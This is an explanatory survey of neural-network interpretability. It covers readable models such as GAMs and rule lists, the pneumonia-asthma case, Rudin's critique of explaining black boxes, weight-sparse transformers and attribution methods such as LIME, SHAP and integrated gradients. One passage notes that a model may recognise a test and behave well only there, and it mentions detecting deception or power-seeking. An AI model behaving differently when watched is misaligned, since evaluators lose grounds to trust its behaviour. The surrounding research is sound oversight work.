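# From explainable AI to mechanistic interpretability

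## What it means to explain a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. It mainly studies neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers rather than on instructions that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. Neural networks can sort photographs, translate, and write text and computer code, but nobody can state the rules behind most of what they do.

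Efforts to explain neural networks are almost as old as the practical success of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) in the early 2010s, but the people involved never agreed on what would count as success. Explainable AI, a movement that was strongest from 2016 to 2021, aimed to give users reasons for a model's decisions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Others argued that in high-stakes settings, people should use models simple enough to understand directly. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it stood for several distinct ideas.

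### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in a neural network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the results and gives out a single number, its activation. In the simplest common design a last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is

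a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a lender's network receives an applicant's income and account balance, both in thousands of dollars, and one of its neurons has the weights 0.2 and 0.5 and the constant −9. For an income of 50 and a balance of 4, the total is 10 + 2 − 9, so the activation is 3. For an income of 40 and an empty account, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. Because both weights are positive, a higher income or balance can raise the activation but never lower it. An input with a negative weight would have the opposite effect.

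Neurons come in layers. In the simplest arrangement, the first layer takes the raw input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The activations across a layer form a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. This is why they call a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer a "direction". For example, if two neurons have the activations 3 and 1, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 2.6. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others.

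Directions matter because a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, need not have its own neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that launched much of the later work on network internals, makes three "speculative claims". The first is that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions.

The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input, or one weight, changes slightly. For the applicant with an income of 50 and a balance of 4, another thousand dollars in the account raises the neuron's activation by 0.5, so the gradient with respect to the balance is 0.5. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a balance of 0, the gradient is zero because a few extra dollars still leave the total below zero, but a balance of 4 would raise the activation to 1. A gradient describes the effect of small changes around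 one input and can miss the effect of somewhat larger ones, which matters for any explanation built on gradients.

### Image classifiers and language models

Most of the research concerns two designs. One is the convolutional network, the usual choice for images in the 2010s. It slides the same small grid of weights across the whole picture, so that a neuron responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The most important example here is InceptionV1, which a Google-led team entered in the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition contest as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of weights and scores it against 1,000 categories, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". It has about 6.8 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

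Some neurons in a neural network have plain meanings. Olah and colleagues found neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each at a particular angle, and a neuron in a later layer that responds to dogs' heads from any side. They also discuss a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A leading hypothesis for why they occur is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

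The second design is the transformer, on which modern language models run. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each possible next token it gives a probability. Every token begins as a list of numbers, its embedding, hundreds of entries long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The layers then add to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the stream after n layers is a plain sum:

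stream = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

The two terms in each bracket correspond to an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies information from them according to those weights. An MLP layer processes each token's stream separately. It contains neurons in the sense above, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the last token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

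*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that opens "A report about the Impressionists". The next word should be "has" rather than "have" because the subject, "report", is singular. The nearest noun is plural, so the model has to bring information forward from "report", several tokens back, and only attention heads can move information between tokens. Without them, a transformer could only guess the next token from the current one, as when it predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also split the score for "has" into the direct contributions of each head and each MLP layer. This additive structure is a large part of why transformers can be studied at all, although GPT-3 already had 96 MLP layers in 2020.

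### What training leaves behind

A neural network's weights come from training, and nobody chooses them. Training starts with more or less random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network does its task. The developers then have the design, the training data and a very long list of numbers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the same point: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

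A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and the programmer can point to the lines of code. Nobody can do the same when a language model summarises a financial document, as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, explains in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, he writes that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

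Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can read every one of them, record every activation and change either at will, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The network is therefore not quite the black box people often call it. But the numbers come without labels, and good outputs don't show what the numbers do, because training measures only the error. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks can give identical answers on every test while one relies on something robust and the other on a shortcut that fails as soon as conditions change.

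### Three questions about a refused loan

Explaining a neural network can mean explaining why it gave a particular output, what information it holds inside, or what procedure produces its outputs. This division follows Davies and Khakzar (2024). *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* compares the study of single outputs to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people by stimulus and response. It compares the turn towards representations and algorithms to the cognitive science that displaced behaviourism in the 1960s. Lipton had earlier made a coarser distinction between understanding how a model works and getting useful information out of it afterwards. He pointed out that people often explain their decisions without revealing anything about how their brains work.

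Why a model refused a loan, what information it holds and what procedure it follows are three questions with different answers. Suppose the lender's neuron from earlier is the whole model, and it approves a loan at an activation of 8 or more. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 scores 3 and is refused. The balance was too low, since at $14,000 the score would have been exactly 8. The only information the model holds is a weighted mix of income and balance. Its procedure is to multiply, add and compare the result with 8. With a model this small, the formula answers all three questions at once. That is roughly the attraction of logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), which the American credit-scoring company FICO uses. According to Lipton, FICO cited interpretability as a reason for the choice.

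If a large network replaces the formula and refuses the same applicant, the usual explanation is a counterfactual one, which states what change would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard example, in which the lender refused because the applicant earned £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. One finds such an explanation by varying the inputs and watching the output, so the model stays as opaque as before, as *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) openly states.

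Several such statements can also be true of the same refusal. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an applicant who would have qualified either by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. Which statement is useful depends on the applicant's circumstances, and the model contains no information about how hard either change would be for the applicant.

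*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses the figures above to illustrate a subtler trap. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank, and learns that she needs $14,000. She reasons that a raise to $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she could reapply successfully at 34. But the explanation covered only a change in her balance, and by then her age and income will have changed too. Her plan is sound if more money never counts against an applicant and small changes in other inputs don't affect the decision. It would work with the one-neuron lender, because age has no effect, more money can only help, and an income of $55,000 with a balance of $14,000 scores 9. A complex network may meet neither condition, and could in principle approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $16,000.

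What information the network holds is a separate question, and a regulator might care about it more than the applicant does. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studies a language model that decides mortgage applications. It compares the results at each credit score for applications under typically Black and typically White names. Approvals rose with the score, and the paper reports no significant difference between the groups in approvals or in the margin of the decision, after allowing for income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and location. This is good evidence about the model's behaviour on these applications, but it doesn't show whether the activations encode the applicant's race, which is the concern in the second half of the title. Finding out requires examining the activations, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict race from them. Even a successful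 probe wouldn't show that the encoded information affects the decision.

Knowing the procedure means knowing the steps the network follows. It might calculate something like a ratio of debt to income and compare it with a threshold, or it might estimate the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood and rely on that. Two networks could refuse the same people using these different procedures and give different results only for a new kind of applicant. Elhage and colleagues compare recovering such steps to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. This answer is the most demanding of the three and the easiest to prove wrong. Someone who has the procedure right should be able to predict how changing the weights would affect the network, as Olah and colleagues point out, and can then test the prediction by making the change.

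Amodei writes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, and that this keeps opaque models out of the business. Whether it does depends largely on which kind of explanation the law requires. A counterfactual explanation can be easy to produce and may satisfy an applicant, but an auditor would learn very little from it about the next ten thousand decisions.

### Six views and their dates

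Researchers took up these questions at different times and with different tools. The table gives the approximate years when each view was most actively studied. These periods overlap, and work on all six views continues.

| View | What its supporters do | Question it mainly addresses | Most active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models | Use a model simple enough for a person to read its rule | What procedure? | 2012–2019 |
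| Explained decisions | Apply a separate method to a finished model to give reasons for single outputs | Why this output? | 2016–2021 |
| Inspected units | Find out what individual neurons respond to, mostly in image models | What information? | 2014–2020 |
| Tested representations | Train probes on activations and study attention patterns | What information? | 2016–2021 |
| Reverse-engineered circuits | Trace how connected parts of a network carry out one task | What procedure? | 2020–2023 |
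| Learned features | Train a second network to split activations into features, then trace how these interact | What information, then what procedure? | 2023 onwards |

Some of these boundaries are matters of judgement. Barez and colleagues say that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019; the table uses a longer span to include the later work on attention. Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic work, which focused on image models, to 2014–2020, and his own company's move into language to 2021. Davies and Khakzar attribute the broad shift from explaining single outputs to studying the model's contents to the growing range of tasks a single model could do. When most networks were classifiers with one task, people wanted to know why a picture got its label. Once a single model trained on general text could do thousands of tasks, it became more important to know what the model had learned.

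AI safety researchers became interested in interpretability because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test, which makes its good behaviour weak evidence of what it will do in use. Amodei compares relying on a model's outputs to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes instead for something like a brain scan that would detect a tendency to deceive or seek power.

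## The case for models that people can read

The oldest of these views is that people should use a model whose rule they can read when a decision matters. Such models were common long before anyone had to argue for them. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which prisoners would violate parole by adding up points. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a man's predicted risk went up if he was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the score could see that it was crude and prejudiced.

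### Trees, rule lists and additive models

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case that leads to a prediction, and each answer determines the next question. A rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Experts wrote such rules by hand in the 1970s. CART, an algorithm that the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984, learned trees from data.

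A generalized additive model (GAM) has a curve for each input instead of rules. For inputs x₁ to xₚ and an outcome y, it has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability P of a yes. The term β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve learned from the data. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where contributions add up, usually the log odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because the terms are only added together, a person can read what age contributes from its curve, whatever the other inputs are.

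Neural networks have no such curves, and in the 1990s several groups tried to extract rules from them. Some turned small networks into finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, and Barez and colleagues see this work as a forerunner of today's circuit research. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, presented TREPAN, which produced decision trees and needed only the network's outputs. When too few training examples reached a branch for TREPAN to choose the next question, it generated new inputs that fitted the branch and ran the network to label them. The tree therefore imitated the network. Craven and Shavlik measured its fidelity, the share of test cases on which the two agreed, and found it high but not perfect. Later tools such as LIME and SHAP apply a similar idea to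 single decisions.

Breiman, meanwhile, had come to think that choosing a readable model often meant losing too much accuracy. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he criticised statisticians who assume a simple model of how their data arose, and sided with those who judge a model by how well it predicts. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, his own method of taking a vote among many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He argued that a simple model that predicts badly is a poor guide to the world, so it is better to get an accurate model first and then extract information from it. He also pointed out that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, so the readable one may be only one of several possible accounts of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the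 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project chose logistic regression even though neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

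The researchers decided against the network because a less accurate system, trained on the same data, had learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team took this to the doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction and sent them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

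The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and looked safe for the same reason. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of about 11%. They used GA2M, an additive model extended with terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of inputs. A person can read each of these terms as a heat map. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The second task in the table was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

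| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

GA2M was the best model on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison includes no neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with GA2M.

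The pneumonia model adds up a term for each factor, so its predictions are easy to follow. A patient whose terms cancel out has log odds of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. If the patient is 86, the age curve adds 0.35 and the risk rises to about 14%. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to about 30% or more. The asthma term was again negative, meaning that asthma appeared to lower the risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw it. The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had missed.

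A model that has learned the asthma pattern scores better on patients from the same hospitals, so testing it on more of them would not have exposed any of this. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. Reading the model helped because the readers knew how hospitals treat asthma.

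### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin turned this practice into a general demand in a paper she first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019. She objects to using a second model to explain the first. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would itself be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which.

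Even if a simple model perfectly imitates the predictions of another, it can use different variables and so explain them wrongly. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Because race helped to predict the scores, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so the simple model could use race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal record, which Rudin thinks may well be the case.

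She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS includes an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it found the best possible rule list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

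The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, though. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't test a simple rule against a powerful learning algorithm. Caruana's table does, at least for ensembles of trees. So does Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team found errors in the data because they could read the results, and correcting these errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

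Rudin also draws the opposite lesson from Breiman's Rashomon effect. If many models fit about equally well, there is a fair chance that one of them is readable. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of arrests, and the evidence supports her claim for that kind of data.

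### Where the argument runs out

The readmission model in Caruana's table has 4,456 terms. Whether anyone can read it depends on which of Lipton's three senses of transparency we use. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each part might have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure might be well understood, for instance because it provably arrives at a single solution. The readmission model fails the first test, but its individual terms do well on the second. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees aren't inherently interpretable, since a large enough one is harder to follow than a small neural network. He also warns against trusting parts because they seem intuitive. For example, the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

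Rudin agrees that no single definition of interpretability is enough, and wants each field to choose its own constraints. This partly answers Lipton, but "use an interpretable model" is then not a definite instruction until someone specifies who needs to understand the model and for what purpose.

Images and language are a bigger problem for readable models. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a table row with 150,528 columns, none of which has a stable meaning, because moving a dog in the picture slightly to the left changes nearly all the values. Most of the work is finding meaningful properties, and deep networks do this far better than any readable model. Rudin acknowledges their large advantage in computer vision, but argues that networks can include some readable structure without losing accuracy. Her example classifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches from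 training photographs, although an opaque network still computes which patches are alike.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for changing language models from the inside, finds that language models built to be interpretable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. One common design, the concept bottleneck, makes every prediction pass through a list of concepts that people have named. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this often reduces accuracy because any information the list leaves out is lost.

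### Language models with most connections removed

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

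To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, replacing each removed activation with its average value. The remaining part was the circuit for the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

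The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

A second circuit, which closes nested lists, measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that what people learn from sparse models carries over to ordinary ones.

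Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of equal capability, both to train and to run. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve both simplicity and capability, but the team hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They hope to build readable models up to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, and to train sparse models that mirror parts of existing dense ones. So this is only partly a return to Rudin's position. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a special model "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

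It is less certain that the model actually uses these circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on English text and, in most cases, also found smaller circuits in sparse models. He then tried a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The full model had never learned to do this, yet removing parts of it still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Drori blames the method of removal, not sparse training. He also suspects that he worsened the problem by replacing removed activations with zero instead of their average. His result is a reason not to judge a circuit by its size. It is weaker evidence against the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes of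 the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without choosing tasks. They had a language model write a short description of when a weight matters, then checked the description on new text. In their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but by this measure most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation.

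Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about whether a passage activated it, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. However, the dense model needed only an eighth as many MLP neurons.

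Others have built larger models with readable designs. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a model at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a modest loss of performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a concept-bottleneck model with more than 100,000 concepts. The concepts' contributions add up much like the terms in Caruana's pneumonia model. A person can look up any one of them, but there are too many for anyone to work through the whole sum.

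## Explaining single decisions: saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it counted towards a model's output. (In this literature, a "feature" is a part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a column in a loan application.) Anyone with an accurate model can use it without retraining. According to Davies and Khakzar, interpreting a network usually meant feature attribution before general-purpose language models.

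"Counted towards" can mean several things, however, and each method makes a different one precise. A network with a single neuron is enough to show this:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

At (1, 1), where both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5. At (1, 0), the total is −0.5, so the output is 0. If each input is either 0 or 1, the output is above 0 only when both are 1.

### Removing parts and taking gradients

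The simplest method is to remove one part of the input and run the model again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with photographs, covering one area at a time to see which ones mattered for the classification. In the small network, when both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. The two drops add up to 1.0, twice the original output. Both measurements are correct, but they can't be shares of the output, because each input contributes nothing here without the other.

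Covering every area of a picture takes many runs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored all the pixels at once with the gradient. If a network's score S for a class were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. Deep networks are not that simple, but close to a given image I₀ they behave roughly as if they were:

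S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here wᵀI is the weighted sum of the pixels. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the weight at each pixel, taking the largest across the three colour channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues also used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although their network was trained only on image labels. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had also trained on object positions.

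In the small network, the gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each input. At (1, 0) both gradients are zero, although raising x₂ to 1 would change the answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives the input no importance even though the output depends on nothing else. A plausible picture is also not good evidence that a saliency map reflects the network, because some kinds of map hardly change when researchers randomise the weights.

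Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Neurons there respond to things like parts of objects, but the layer still preserves where in the picture each thing is. It consists of many grids of activations, A¹, A² and so on, and each grid shows where one pattern occurs. For a class with score y, the method computes

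αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid

heat map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

The first line measures how strongly each pattern raises the score, and the second adds up the grids, weighted by these measurements. The maximum removes negative areas, which probably belong to other objects. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heat map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the one for "boxer" covers only the dog, whereas an earlier gradient method gave nearly the same picture for both. The disadvantage is low resolution, since the grid had only 14 by 14 cells in the common networks of the time.

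### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to gradients and looks at larger changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make thousands of altered copies of an input by deleting words or greying out patches of a picture. They run the model on every copy, then fit a small linear model to the results. The explanation g is the one that minimises

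Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum is over the altered copies z, f is the original model, the weights of g are the scores, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many words or patches the explanation may use.

The small network at (1, 1) has only four copies, with outputs 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. If each removal halves a copy's weight, both inputs score 0.33. If all four copies count equally, both score 0.25, and if the fit concentrates on the nearest copies, the scores approach 0.5. Nothing in the network determines which weighting to use.

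Such differences don't matter much when the aim is to find a gross error. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that one prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with Caruana's asthma rule, testing could not reveal the mistake, but a person who knew the subject recognised it immediately.

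LIME can attribute a prediction only to the parts of the input it switches off. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, no individual patch is responsible, so LIME can't identify the cause. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear explanation will fit well, although LIME can at least measure how poor the fit is.

### Dividing up the output

Integrated gradients and SHAP both require the scores to add up. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. They then move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and add up the gradients of the network F along the way:

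IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the small network's output stays at zero for the first three quarters of the way. Over the last quarter both gradients are 1, so each input scores 0.25 and the total is 0.5. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms because they didn't trust experiments. If blanking out the top-scoring pixels lowers the output, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply never have seen such a strange picture. The main axioms are:

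- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one place and the outputs differ, that place gets a nonzero score. An input that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
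- Symmetry: interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores.

Adding up gradients along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies the first four axioms, but only the straight line always satisfies the fifth as well. Implementation invariance means that these scores can't distinguish two networks that reach identical outputs by different procedures.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. They reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average over every possible order. With M inputs, the score of input i is

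φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over all sets S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the inputs in S. If an input of zero counts as absent in the small network, then at (1, 1) x₁ adds nothing to the output when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Its score is the average of the two, 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee require the scores to have three properties. The scores and a base value must add up to the output (local accuracy), and an absent input must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall (consistency). Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee them. In the example with halved weights, the fitted model gives 0.44 at (1, 1), where the network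 gives 0.5. Lundberg and Lee showed that with a different choice of weights, LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values, and they called this version Kernel SHAP.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions even though both uniqueness theorems are correct, because each theorem singles out one method from a different class. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute half to each, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the results "somewhat subjective".

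To use SHAP, one must also decide how to fill in the inputs that are treated as unknown. One option is to draw their values at random from other cases, and another is to draw only values that are likely given the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options agree only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the first option gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0, while the second gives each 0.25. The second result might suggest that the model uses x₂, which is close to the mistake that Rudin suspected in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

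The table collects the results for the small network at (1, 1).

| Method | What the score measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Output lost without this input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, weight halved per removal | Slope of a simple model fitted nearby | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Share of the change along a straight line | 0.25 | 0.25 |
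| Shapley values from (0, 0) | Average change over all orders | 0.25 | 0.25 |

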